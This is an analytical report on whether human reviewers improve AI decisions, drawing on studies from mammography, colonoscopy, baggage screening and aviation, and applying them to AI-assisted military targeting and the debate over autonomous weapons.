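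These accounts are less contradictory than they seem. If a database wrongly lists a school as part of a base, software that relies on it may recommend the school as a target, and a person who checks the recommendation against the same database will agree. Military experts told Albergotti that reviewers would normally have looked at the target again in the last day or two before the strike. But unless they compared old and new satellite images, they would have had little reason to doubt the target. The radiologists made a related mistake when they treated an AI's reading of an X-ray as independent evidence.

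### Why incidents cannot settle the comparison

We can't decide whether supervised targeting was the wrong arrangement in Minab without knowing what would have happened under the alternatives. The same strike could easily have happened without AI. In 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people after the CIA supplied wrong target data based partly on old maps. Military planners had assumed the agency had verified the site, according to the New York Times.

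It is just as hard to know what AI would have done without people. A system that acted on the outdated label would have attacked the school too. Albergotti argues that AI could have prevented the strike because it can compare many satellite images and search public information, including Iranian business listings that included the school. That is plausible, but the system in use is not known to have made such a check. A human reviewer with more time might have found the school in the same way.

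One known disaster among 13,000 targets also does not establish an error rate of 1 in 13,000, because nobody has published an assessment of the other targets. To show the effect of AI or human review, even a reliable rate would have to be compared with the rate for similar targets chosen without AI, or attacked without review. The number of deaths is a poor substitute for an error rate, since the same targeting error would have killed far fewer people if the school had been empty.

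Incident records are also selective, as they are in aviation. If a reviewer rejects a proposed target, no attack follows and no journalist investigates. A list of mistaken strikes therefore leaves out these overrides, whether helpful or harmful.

Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces cannot know whether AI tools help or hurt unless they check the results of the attacks that used them. They would have to check many attacks, because serious errors are presumably uncommon. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing an error rate of 1% from one of 2% requires assessing about 2,300 targets under each arrangement being compared. There were more than five times that many targets in the first month of the war in Iran. If investigators established what was at each site, and did the same for a sample of the proposals that people rejected,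 they could check Maven's recommendations and the final human decisions against the same facts.

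## What separates the teams that win from those that lose

In the cases so far, some teams did better than the AI alone, but most did worse or were never compared with it. The table compares twelve of them. A dash means a feature is unknown or does not apply, and "shared errors" is a rough judgement of how often the person and the AI failed on the same cases.

| Case | Stronger alone | Extra information for the person | Shared errors | Prevalence | Time per decision | Feedback on errors | Team against the AI alone |
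|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish screening trial (MASAI) | — | — | — | Under 1% | — | Months later | AI alone not tested |
| NHS arbitration | AI more sensitive, person more specific | Earlier mammograms | — | 1.6% | — | — | Fewer false alarms, more missed cancers |
| Chest X-rays | AI | Clinical history | Some | 15% | — | Examples beforehand | Probably worse |
| Written cases (GPT-4, 2023) | AI | None | — | — | About 10 minutes | — | Worse |
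| Melanoma, 12 dermatologists | AI | None | Few | 50% | — | Once, halfway | Worse |
| Bombs hidden in electronics | AI | None | Probably many | 4% | Seconds | — | Worse |
| Recognisable bombs | — | None | Some | 12% | Seconds | — | Better |
| Fraudulent orders | — | — | — | 15% | About 50 seconds | — | AI alone not tested |
| Simulated flight | AI, narrowly | Gauges | Few | — | — | — | About equal |
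| Inventory game | About equal | — | — | — | — | Yes | Better on average |
| Images divided between person and AI | AI | None | — | — | — | — | Better |
| Maven tests | Person | — | — | — | — | — | Team not tested |

No single feature separates the wins from the losses. The AI was stronger than the human in most of the losses, but also in the image experiment, where the team won. Extra information did not guarantee a win. The twelve cases are too few and too incomplete to support a statistical conclusion, but they suggest which conditions matter.

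### What the winning teams had

A team can correct an error only if one of its members avoids it. In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025) examined 26 breast cancers on which an AI and at least one radiologist had disagreed. The cancers the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those radiologists missed. The AI and the radiologists therefore seem to miss different kinds of tumour, although a sample of disagreements alone cannot show how often both miss the same cancer.

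A human-AI team can lose to the AI alone even when the humans' errors are nearly unrelated to the AI's. In the melanoma experiment, the dermatologists and the AI were both wrong on 8% of images. Unrelated errors would have coincided on about 6%, so the correlation between their errors was only about 0.09. If the team had always chosen the correct answer when either the dermatologists or the AI gave it, it would have scored 92%. It scored 74%, below the AI's 82%, because the dermatologists were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

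People in the winning teams could tell when to overrule the AI because they had a specific reason to reject its output. Screeners recognised ordinary bombs, bird identifiers spotted the AI's mistakes, and players of the inventory game noticed a missing shipment.

Separate information can give people such a reason, but only if they use it. In the simulated flights, people often followed wrong prompts even when the gauges contradicted them. Radiologists did better when they had the clinical history, but not when they had the AI's predictions, which they combined badly with their own readings.

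Dividing the work avoids some of these problems, because nobody has to choose between two verdicts on the same question. In the image experiment, each image went to either the AI or the person. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had the AI split each question into parts, and people answered the parts it was unsure about. Compared with unaided people, this raised accuracy by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts, but did not improve it on detecting deception. Xu and colleagues suspect that the AI split the deception cases into questions about the topic of the conversation, which did not help people decide whether anyone was lying.

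### How shared errors limit a team

Suppose a person and an AI are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and each knows how strong its own evidence is. Under the standard statistical model of detection, the best possible way of combining them gives these results:

| Correlation between the errors in their evidence | Best possible team accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 83% |
| 0.9 | 81% |

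The more the human's and the AI's errors overlap, the less either can add. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, try to find the point at which a team can no longer gain. They assume normally distributed evidence and a rule that combines the partners' answers and confidence levels. Their result does not cover discussions in which the partners reach an answer neither had at first.

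Guo and colleagues conclude that, under the decision rules their theorem covers, a team can beat its better member only if the correlation between the partners' errors is below a threshold, ρ\*. For two equally accurate partners who do little better than guessing, ρ\* is roughly equal to their accuracy.

That prohibition looks too strong. For partners with equal accuracy *a*, the published formula reduces to ρ\* = *a*²/(1 − *a*). This gives a threshold of 0.5 when *a* is 0.5, but 3.2 when *a* is 0.8, which is impossible because no correlation can exceed 1. The paper lists the threshold for partners who are 80% accurate as 0.8. In the paper's statistical model, two equally good partners can always gain at least a little unless their evidence is identical.

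The threshold works better as a rough guide. Guo and colleagues tested it on 4,000 pairings of people with image classifiers. Combining the partners' answers raised accuracy by an average of 4.2 points in pairs below the threshold and 0.3 points in pairs above it, which was not clearly different from zero. The gain also varied with how much the partners differed in how well their confidence tracked their accuracy. It was 5.8 points in the pairs that differed most and 2.1 points in those that differed least. A large difference helps because the team can rely on the partner whose confidence is more informative.

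These calculations assume that somebody knows how the partners' errors are related. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask what happens when a person does not know how good the AI is. In their main model, the person estimates a quantity and knows only that the AI's output tracks the truth to some minimum degree. The person can be sure of benefiting from the AI only if:

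γ < δ × (share of the variation in the person's estimates that is error)

Here δ is the lowest plausible covariance between the AI's output and the truth, and γ is the highest plausible covariance between the AI's errors and the person's. The condition holds if their errors are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions. If their errors are similar, meeting it takes a better AI or a less accurate person. An expert whose estimates contain little error is therefore unlikely to meet the condition with an AI of unknown quality that makes similar mistakes.

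The result rules out a guaranteed improvement, but an expert may still benefit in practice. Byun and Wilder also show that a person who knew exactly how the AI's output related to the truth and to their own estimates could benefit from any new information in it. They compare the team only with the human alone, so even a guaranteed improvement would be augmentation and would not show that the team beats the AI. They found that the errors of people and language models were positively correlated on real forecasting and social science questions, which makes improvement harder.

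### Why no fixed rule is safe

A team that follows whichever partner is more confident can do worse than either partner alone, even if both are calibrated, meaning that they are right 90% of the time when they say they are 90% sure. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) prove this in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*.

| Confidence and answers | Cases | Person right | AI right | Team right |
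|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 90% sure, same answer | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Both 60% sure, same answer | 45 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Person 90% sure, AI 60% sure, different answers | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| AI 90% sure, person 60% sure, different answers | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 75 | 75 | 70 |

Suppose two partners each judge the same 100 cases. Each is 90% sure in 50 cases and right in 45 of them, and 60% sure in the other 50 and right in 30. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the more confident one can be wrong every time they disagree. Calibration describes a partner's record across all cases, and disagreements are an unusual selection of them.

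The theorem applies to yes-or-no questions where calibrated partners state probabilities and a fixed rule turns those probabilities into an answer. Under these conditions, any rule guaranteed never to do worse than the less accurate partner must essentially always follow the same partner. The theorem rules out only a guarantee that holds in every setting, so a particular team can still win in a particular setting.

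Peng and colleagues identify conditions under which the theorem does not apply to a team. One is that the person and the AI make independent errors, which nobody can guarantee when both look at the same evidence. Another is that the team has a record of how the two behave together. In the example, a team that had studied its past disagreements would follow the less confident partner and score 80. This is a strong reason to give people feedback on their disagreements with the AI as well as on their overall accuracy.

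The theorem also has an exception that lets a rule safely follow one partner by default and allow the other to overrule that partner only when completely certain. Being 95% sure is not enough, because that figure may not hold in the cases where the two disagree. People who feel certain can still be wrong, so the exception applies only if the overruling partner is never wrong when certain. Similarly, pilots must follow a collision avoidance instruction unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

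### Whether beating both partners is the right goal

Researchers often use "complementarity" for what this report calls synergy. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) argue in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that it is a poor measure of good joint work on its own. Existing theories of complementarity, they argue, offer little guidance on how a person and an AI should reconcile their judgements. They also point out that researchers can establish complementarity only after they know the right answers, so it cannot help a doctor decide whose opinion to follow today. An update to the AI, or a change in how people use it, could make an old result obsolete.

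Complementarity is also relative, so a team that is right 40% of the time achieves it if its members are each right only 35% of the time alone. It doesn't account for the size of the gain or the time, training and attention the gain requires, and an average improvement can hide worse results for some groups of people. A higher overall score can also come with more serious errors, as when the NHS arbitrators avoided false alarms but missed more cancers.

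Complementarity is the right test of the claim that a supervised system is more accurate than either partner alone, because that claim is about relative accuracy. Ferrario and colleagues would keep complementarity as one piece of evidence that a team is reliable, alongside others such as stability after updates. That is sensible when choosing a system, since a hospital might reasonably prefer a slightly less accurate team if it is fairer or easier to hold responsible.

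### What happens as the AI improves

As the AI improves, a reviewer has fewer errors to correct and more correct outputs to reject by mistake. Suppose a reviewer of yes-or-no decisions catches half of the AI's errors and wrongly rejects 5% of its correct outputs.

| AI alone | AI with this reviewer | Share of correct outputs a reviewer could reject and still break even |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 86.0% | 12.5% |
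| 90% | 90.5% | 5.6% |
| 95% | 92.8% | 2.6% |
| 99% | 94.6% | 0.5% |

The same reviewer raises the weakest AI's performance by six points but lowers the strongest AI's by more than four. In the subway baggage experiment, the team's advantage also shrank as the detector improved.

The table probably overstates the reviewer's performance, because it assumes that they keep catching half of the errors. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that inspectors, like airport screeners, miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so checking very accurate output may cost more. It also cites a result by Bastani and Cachon that keeping supervisors vigilant requires more pay as the AI improves. In an experiment by Dell'Acqua (2022), described in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), recruiters with a better AI read applications less carefully and made worse decisions than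 those with a deliberately weaker one.

People may be able to correct few of an AI's mistakes. Xu and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, on a varied set of difficult questions. It was right 68.9% of the time, while majority votes of ordinary online participants were right 49.9% of the time. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so always choosing correctly between their answers would have raised the score to about 78%. Choosing by confidence raised it only to 69.3%, because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

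The researchers also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, on the questions where it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. But they improved by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant. Specialists might do better than these participants, though stronger models would make fewer errors for them to find.

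A reviewer who has information the AI lacks, such as earlier mammograms, can remain useful, but only until the AI has that information too. A hospital that connected its AI to earlier images and patient records would need to measure again what the reviewer adds.

### Whether working with AI weakens unaided skill

Reviewers may also become worse at a task if they rely on AI for part of it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. After the centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen, the date determined whether it was switched on.

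The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained significant after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

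The comparison was not randomised, so AI may not have caused the drop. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the two groups of patients differed and that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani notes that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived. Busier doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months.

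Another objection, which Margondai and colleagues repeat, is that secondary measures did not fall significantly. This is less persuasive for the average number of adenomas per patient, which fell from 0.54 to 0.43. That measure fell by about a fifth, as the main result did, and the study may have been too small to confirm the drop. The number of advanced adenomas, however, hardly changed.

In a letter responding to the study by Budzyń and colleagues, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may shift their attention to other parts of the job when AI reliably handles one. They recommend regular practice with the AI off and separate checks of performance with and without it. Budzyń and colleagues reply that their study raises hypotheses that need to be tested in proper trials.

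A later Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before using AI and 27.2% after it was removed. For inexperienced doctors, the figures were 31.9% and 36.3%. Neither change was statistically significant after adjusting for differences between patients where the analysis called for it.

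Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary, which would fit a change of habit better than a loss of skill. Even a temporary effect could distort trials in which the same doctors work with and without AI, because doctors who do worse without AI would make it look more helpful. This could apply to MASAI, where the same radiologists read both groups' mammograms.

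For a reviewer, the more important skill is noticing what the AI has missed while it is switched on. Neither colonoscopy study measured that.

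## How far the evidence carries over to targeting

Someone could use the results from medicine, security screening and aviation to argue against human supervision of weapons. The argument has four premises:

1. Human-AI teams are usually less accurate than the better partner working alone.
2. In targeting, the AI is the better partner, or soon will be.
3. Targeting resembles the tasks that researchers have studied.
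4. Armed forces should use the most accurate arrangement.

If all four are true, armed forces should generally let AI attack without human approval. But the first is true only on average, and each of the others is doubtful for at least some kinds of targeting.

### Whether the AI is the better partner

The meta-analyses support the first premise as a statement about averages, especially when the AI performs better than the human. But some teams did beat the AI alone, such as the screeners looking for recognisable bombs.

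The second premise has less evidence to support it. Maven was less accurate than human analysts in the Pentagon's tests, though it may have improved since. If the AI is still less accurate, adding a person probably helps.

Some writers, including the roboticist Ronald Arkin and the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller, expect AI to come to outperform soldiers. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2023) argues that critics compare machines with an idealised soldier who sees accurately and stays calm, while real soldiers get tired, frightened and angry. He describes an experiment in which naval officers judged the threat from approaching aircraft in six 18-minute simulated scenarios. The officers paid too little attention to how common each kind of aircraft was and how reliable their sources were, and they gave more weight to evidence that supported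 their conclusions. Experienced officers showed the same biases as trainees.

This is a good reason not to assume people are accurate, but Heller reports no results for a machine judging the same aircraft. His evidence about machines comes from easier settings. One system sorted photos of consumer goods with about 95% accuracy, and a security product recognised certain weapons with nearly 95% certainty. Even if that product wrongly flagged only 5% of unarmed people, most of its alarms would be false in a crowd where few people carried weapons. Heller accepts that autonomous weapons may not yet comply with the law as well as soldiers do.

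Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, replies that nobody has the statistics on human targeting errors that such a comparison would need. Bo also considers it the wrong comparison, because most armed forces plan to have people and AI work together. This describes their plans fairly, but it does not show that human-AI teams are more accurate than AI alone, and Bo offers no figures for either.

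The answer may also differ between targeting tasks. An AI could be better than a soldier at finding vehicles in satellite images but worse at working out who is using them.

### How targeting differs from the tasks studied

Unlike a tumour, an enemy can try to deceive the AI. Smugglers also hide things, but the baggage experiments used prepared images, so nobody was adapting to the detector. Viveros Álvarez (2024), in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, warns that an opponent could feed an AI inputs that make it mistake civilian infrastructure for a military target. Heller points out that people fall for deception too. Fighters have pretended to surrender or to be civilians for centuries, and they would have stopped if it never worked. But this doesn't show that the same tricks fool people and machines equally often. If a pattern painted on a roof confuses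 only the software, a reviewer with a separate view of the building can correct the mistake. The risk of deception is therefore a reason for human supervision, provided that the reviewer sees more than the AI's output.

Conditions also change quickly in war. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that data from one conflict may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another. An AI that outperformed its reviewer in testing may do worse than the reviewer in the field. This too favours supervision, but only if the reviewer notices that the AI has become less reliable. When Liu and colleagues gave human-AI teams unfamiliar examples in three tasks, the teams did not beat the AI alone. Armed forces could instead restrict an autonomous weapon to conditions they have tested it in. Blanchard and Bruun list limits on target types, area and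 duration among the ways to control such weapons before an attack begins.

The truth is also harder to establish after a strike than after a biopsy. The evidence may be under rubble in enemy territory, and the attacker may not look for it. Reviewers who never find out what was hit cannot learn when to overrule the AI, which weakens the case for supervision. This also weakens the case for autonomy, because developers need the same information to correct the AI and to show that it performs better than the reviewers.

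Reviewers may also have only seconds to decide, compared with minutes for doctors. The Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine reported on Lavender, an AI system that marked people in Gaza as suspected members of armed groups. According to Human Rights Watch's account of that report, officers spent about 20 seconds on each person before a strike and in many cases checked only that the target was male, although they knew that the system made mistakes. Such a short check probably does little to improve accuracy. Airport screeners also decide within seconds, but they look for things that are visible in the image.

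How much this counts against supervision depends on who creates the time pressure. An incoming missile forces a decision in seconds, and Heller expects combat between machines to become too fast for people to control. A fixed target such as a building will usually still be there an hour later. In 2025, British forces in Estonia tested ASGARD, a system meant to cut targeting time from hours or days to minutes. Human Rights Watch argues that armed forces cannot use time pressure they created themselves to excuse skipping precautions. If reviews of fixed targets are too hasty, the obvious remedy is to allow more time.

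The most important difference between targeting and the other fields may be that a target's legal status often depends on context. Unlike a cancer diagnosis, which depends on the tissue itself, the status of a bus depends on how people are using it. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and returns to civilian use before the strike. The bus looks the same throughout. Viveros Álvarez fears that after enemy fighters misuse one school bus or ambulance, an AI might treat all such vehicles as lawful targets.

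Heller thinks critics exaggerate this problem. A uniform, a white flag and raised hands are all visible, and the legal test is whether soldiers have clearly shown that they are surrendering, not what they privately intend. Human Rights Watch gives the example of a frightened mother who runs after two children playing with toy guns near a soldier. Heller thinks a machine could tell toy guns from real ones, or understand what the mother is shouting, as well as a soldier could. Bo objects that complying with the law takes more than recognising objects. An attacker must also judge, for example, whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage.

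Heller is persuasive about uniforms and white flags, but his reply does not work for the bus, because no picture of it shows whether it is a lawful target. A high score for recognising vehicles therefore does not establish that an AI can recognise lawful targets. A reviewer who knows how people are using the bus has information that the AI lacks, much like the radiologists who had the patient's clinical history. This favours human supervision, unless the reviewer and the AI rely on the same outdated records, as they may have done before the strike on the school in Minab.

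The ICRC wants to limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. The tasks researchers have studied are closer to this kind of targeting than to any other, because one can mostly tell from the object's appearance whether it is a lawful target. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), armed forces already use autonomous weapons against such objects, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision.

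Finally, an attack cannot be undone. In breast screening and baggage screening, a flag normally leads to another check, so a false alarm causes delay and worry. In targeting, approval may be the last check, so a reviewer who removes false alarms is more valuable than in screening, even if some real targets escape. In the NHS study, arbitrators missed one extra cancer for every 21 false alarms they avoided, which is a debatable trade for patients. Many people would readily let one enemy truck escape to prevent 21 attacks on civilian trucks, but that trade is harder to accept if the missed target is a missile heading for a city.

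Viveros Álvarez points out that mistakes also add up when armed forces attack on a large scale. If 1% of targets are wrong, an armed force that strikes 1,000 targets a day makes 10 wrongful attacks a day.

### Whether the most accurate arrangement is the best

Under the fourth premise, every error counts equally, whether it is a wrongful attack or a missed lawful target. In an invented example, an AI examines 1,000 objects, of which 100 are lawful targets. It has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, so it would attack 90 of the targets and 45 of the 900 other objects. A reviewer who can only block attacks stops 9 of the 45 wrongful attacks but also 9 of the 90 lawful ones.

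| | AI alone | AI with reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful targets attacked | 90 | 81 |
| Lawful targets missed | 10 | 19 |
| Non-targets attacked | 45 | 36 |
| Total errors | 55 | 55 |

Both arrangements are 94.5% accurate, so the fourth premise gives no reason to prefer either. Yet the reviewer has prevented nine wrongful attacks at the cost of nine missed targets. To decide whether this is an improvement, we have to say how bad each error is. Let *w* be the number of missed targets that would be as bad as one wrongful attack. The reviewer improves the result if:

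*w* × wrongful attacks stopped > lawful attacks stopped

The result also depends on how many of the 45 wrongful attacks the reviewer catches. In the table, the reviewer is always assumed to stop 9 lawful attacks.

| Wrongful attacks stopped | Change in total errors | Reviewer helps if *w* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 more | 3 |
| 9 | None | 1 |
| 18 | 9 fewer | 0.5 |

A reviewer who stops only 3 wrongful attacks makes the system less accurate, but is still worth having if a wrongful attack is more than three times as bad as a missed target. One who stops 18 is worth having even if a missed target is somewhat worse than a wrongful attack.

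Strong concern for civilians, expressed as a high *w*, can be a reason not to use the system at all, as well as a reason to supervise it. If a wrongful attack is as bad as 10 missed targets, the errors of the AI alone are as bad as 460 missed targets, and those of the AI with the original reviewer are as bad as 379. Attacking nothing would miss only 100. For the system to be better than attacking nothing, the reviewer would have to stop at least 37 of the 45 wrongful attacks while still blocking only 9 lawful ones.

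Instead of adding a reviewer, armed forces could also set the AI to attack only when it is more certain. Under the standard statistical model of detection, if this stricter setting reduced its hits to 81 lawful targets, it would attack about 18 non-targets, half as many as with the reviewer. This works only if the AI tends to be less certain when it is wrong. If an enemy has deceived it or its records are out of date, it may be certain and wrong, and a reviewer with other information could do more good than a stricter setting.

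There is no agreed value for *w*. Bo suggests that avoiding false positives is arguably as important as avoiding false negatives, because the laws of war balance humanity against military necessity. Taken literally, this would make *w* equal to 1 and the example a tie. Most people would probably choose a higher value for a truck far from the front and a lower one for an incoming missile. States have not agreed on a tolerable error rate either, and Bo asks whether a rate of 50% or 70% would make a weapon inherently indiscriminate. The term "error rate" is also ambiguous, since the AI in the example is wrong about 5.5% of all objects and 5% of non-targets, but a third of its attacks hit something that is not a lawful target.

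### Where the main positions disagree

Heller rejects real-time supervision because people under pressure may trust a machine too much or too little. Only too little trust can make a team less accurate than the AI alone. He instead proposes "meaningful human certification", in which people would choose lawful kinds of targets before a battle and check that the weapon can identify them at least as well as soldiers can. They would have more time to think than someone supervising the weapon during an attack.

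This fits the evidence that hurried reviewers often add little. But people also make mistakes when they have time, as the outdated target data for Minab suggest. A certificate issued before a battle also cannot reflect what happens afterwards, so it suits warships better than buses, whose use can change.

Defenders of supervised targeting, such as Scharre, expect people to help most when conditions are unfamiliar. Deception, changing conditions and missing context all support this view. But reviewers can help in these cases only if they have separate information and enough time to use it, which was apparently not the case with Lavender. Bo suggests that hurried approval of AI-generated targets has more potential for error than autonomous weapons, because of its speed and scale. That is possible, but no measurements confirm it.

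Human Rights Watch has called for binding rules on autonomous weapons and an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions, even if a person approves each attack. Part of its reasoning is that armed forces are adopting AI faster than they can test it, and that people may accept its conclusions without being able to tell how unreliable they are. If AI makes human judgement worse, AI targeting supervised by people could be less accurate than targeting without AI. The published military evidence is too limited to rule this out.

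The ICRC takes a position in between. In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), it calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. It would let armed forces use the rest, but restrict where, when and against which targets. It also disputes the claim that more precise technology protects civilians, because the most technologically advanced conflicts have brought widespread devastation.

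The damage also depends on how many attacks an armed force makes and what it chooses to hit, so this does not show that the technology is inaccurate. But it is a good reason not to judge a weapon only by its error rate. If AI halves the share of attacks that go wrong but triples the number of attacks, the number that go wrong rises by half.

### Reasons for human control that do not depend on accuracy

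Better measurements could settle much of this disagreement. Other reasons for human control would remain even if an autonomous weapon made fewer mistakes than any person or team.

One is responsibility. If a weapon kills civilians by mistake, someone should have to answer for it, and a lower error rate does not determine who. Heller replies that this problem already exists, because a soldier who honestly mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank has usually committed no crime. Bo agrees that the problem exists but does not think we should accept it. Programmers, data labellers, commanders and operators all influence an AI-supported attack, so it can be hard to find the person whose decision caused the harm.

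Adding a person who approves the attack does not necessarily solve the problem of who is responsible for it. Bo cites research on aviation accidents in which blame stayed with the pilots even as automation took over more of the flying. An officer with 20 seconds per target could likewise be blamed for a decision they had little power to change. To hold someone responsible fairly, armed forces have to give that person enough information, time and authority to refuse.

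The dignity objection is that a machine should not select a human being to kill. Christof Heyns, a former United Nations expert on unlawful killings whom Heller quotes, argued that a machine cannot do justice to such a decision "even if it may be more accurate than humans". An ICRC expert quoted in JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) objected that autonomous weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". In August 2026, Guterres and Spoljaric, the heads of the United Nations and the ICRC, called the autonomous targeting of people a "moral red line".

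Heller answers that the weapon decides nothing, because the people who programmed and activated it have already decided whom it will attack. But they decided about a category of people, and Heyns wanted a human being to consider each use of force afresh. Heller accepts that no evidence could disprove the view that killing by machine is wrong in itself. That objection does not apply to a weapon that destroys an unmanned radar, though, and adding a human reviewer does not always meet it. A reviewer who checks only that the target is male hardly gives that person's life the consideration Heyns had in mind.

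There are also legal reasons. The ICRC stresses that the people who use a weapon must comply with the laws of war and that the weapon cannot do so for them, so a commander with a very accurate weapon still has to judge whether using it is lawful. The ICRC would allow some autonomous weapons to be used without a person approving every attack, provided their users can anticipate and limit their effects. Some proposed rules do depend on performance. The draft that the ICRC supported in August 2026 would require weapons to identify targets reliably, and armed forces to test them in realistic and varied conditions.

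States have not turned that draft into law. In November 2026, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which these talks take place, met in Geneva. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that they could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. According to Løvold (2026) in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, they agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left the instrument's legal status open.

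The objection to autonomous weapons that Heller finds most persuasive is that they could make wars easier to start. Voters in democracies are less willing to support a war if they expect many of their own soldiers or foreign civilians to die, and autonomous weapons could reduce both kinds of death. The objection becomes stronger as the weapons become more accurate. But it applies equally to supervised targeting if that works as well as its defenders hope, so it is not a reason to prefer supervision to autonomy.
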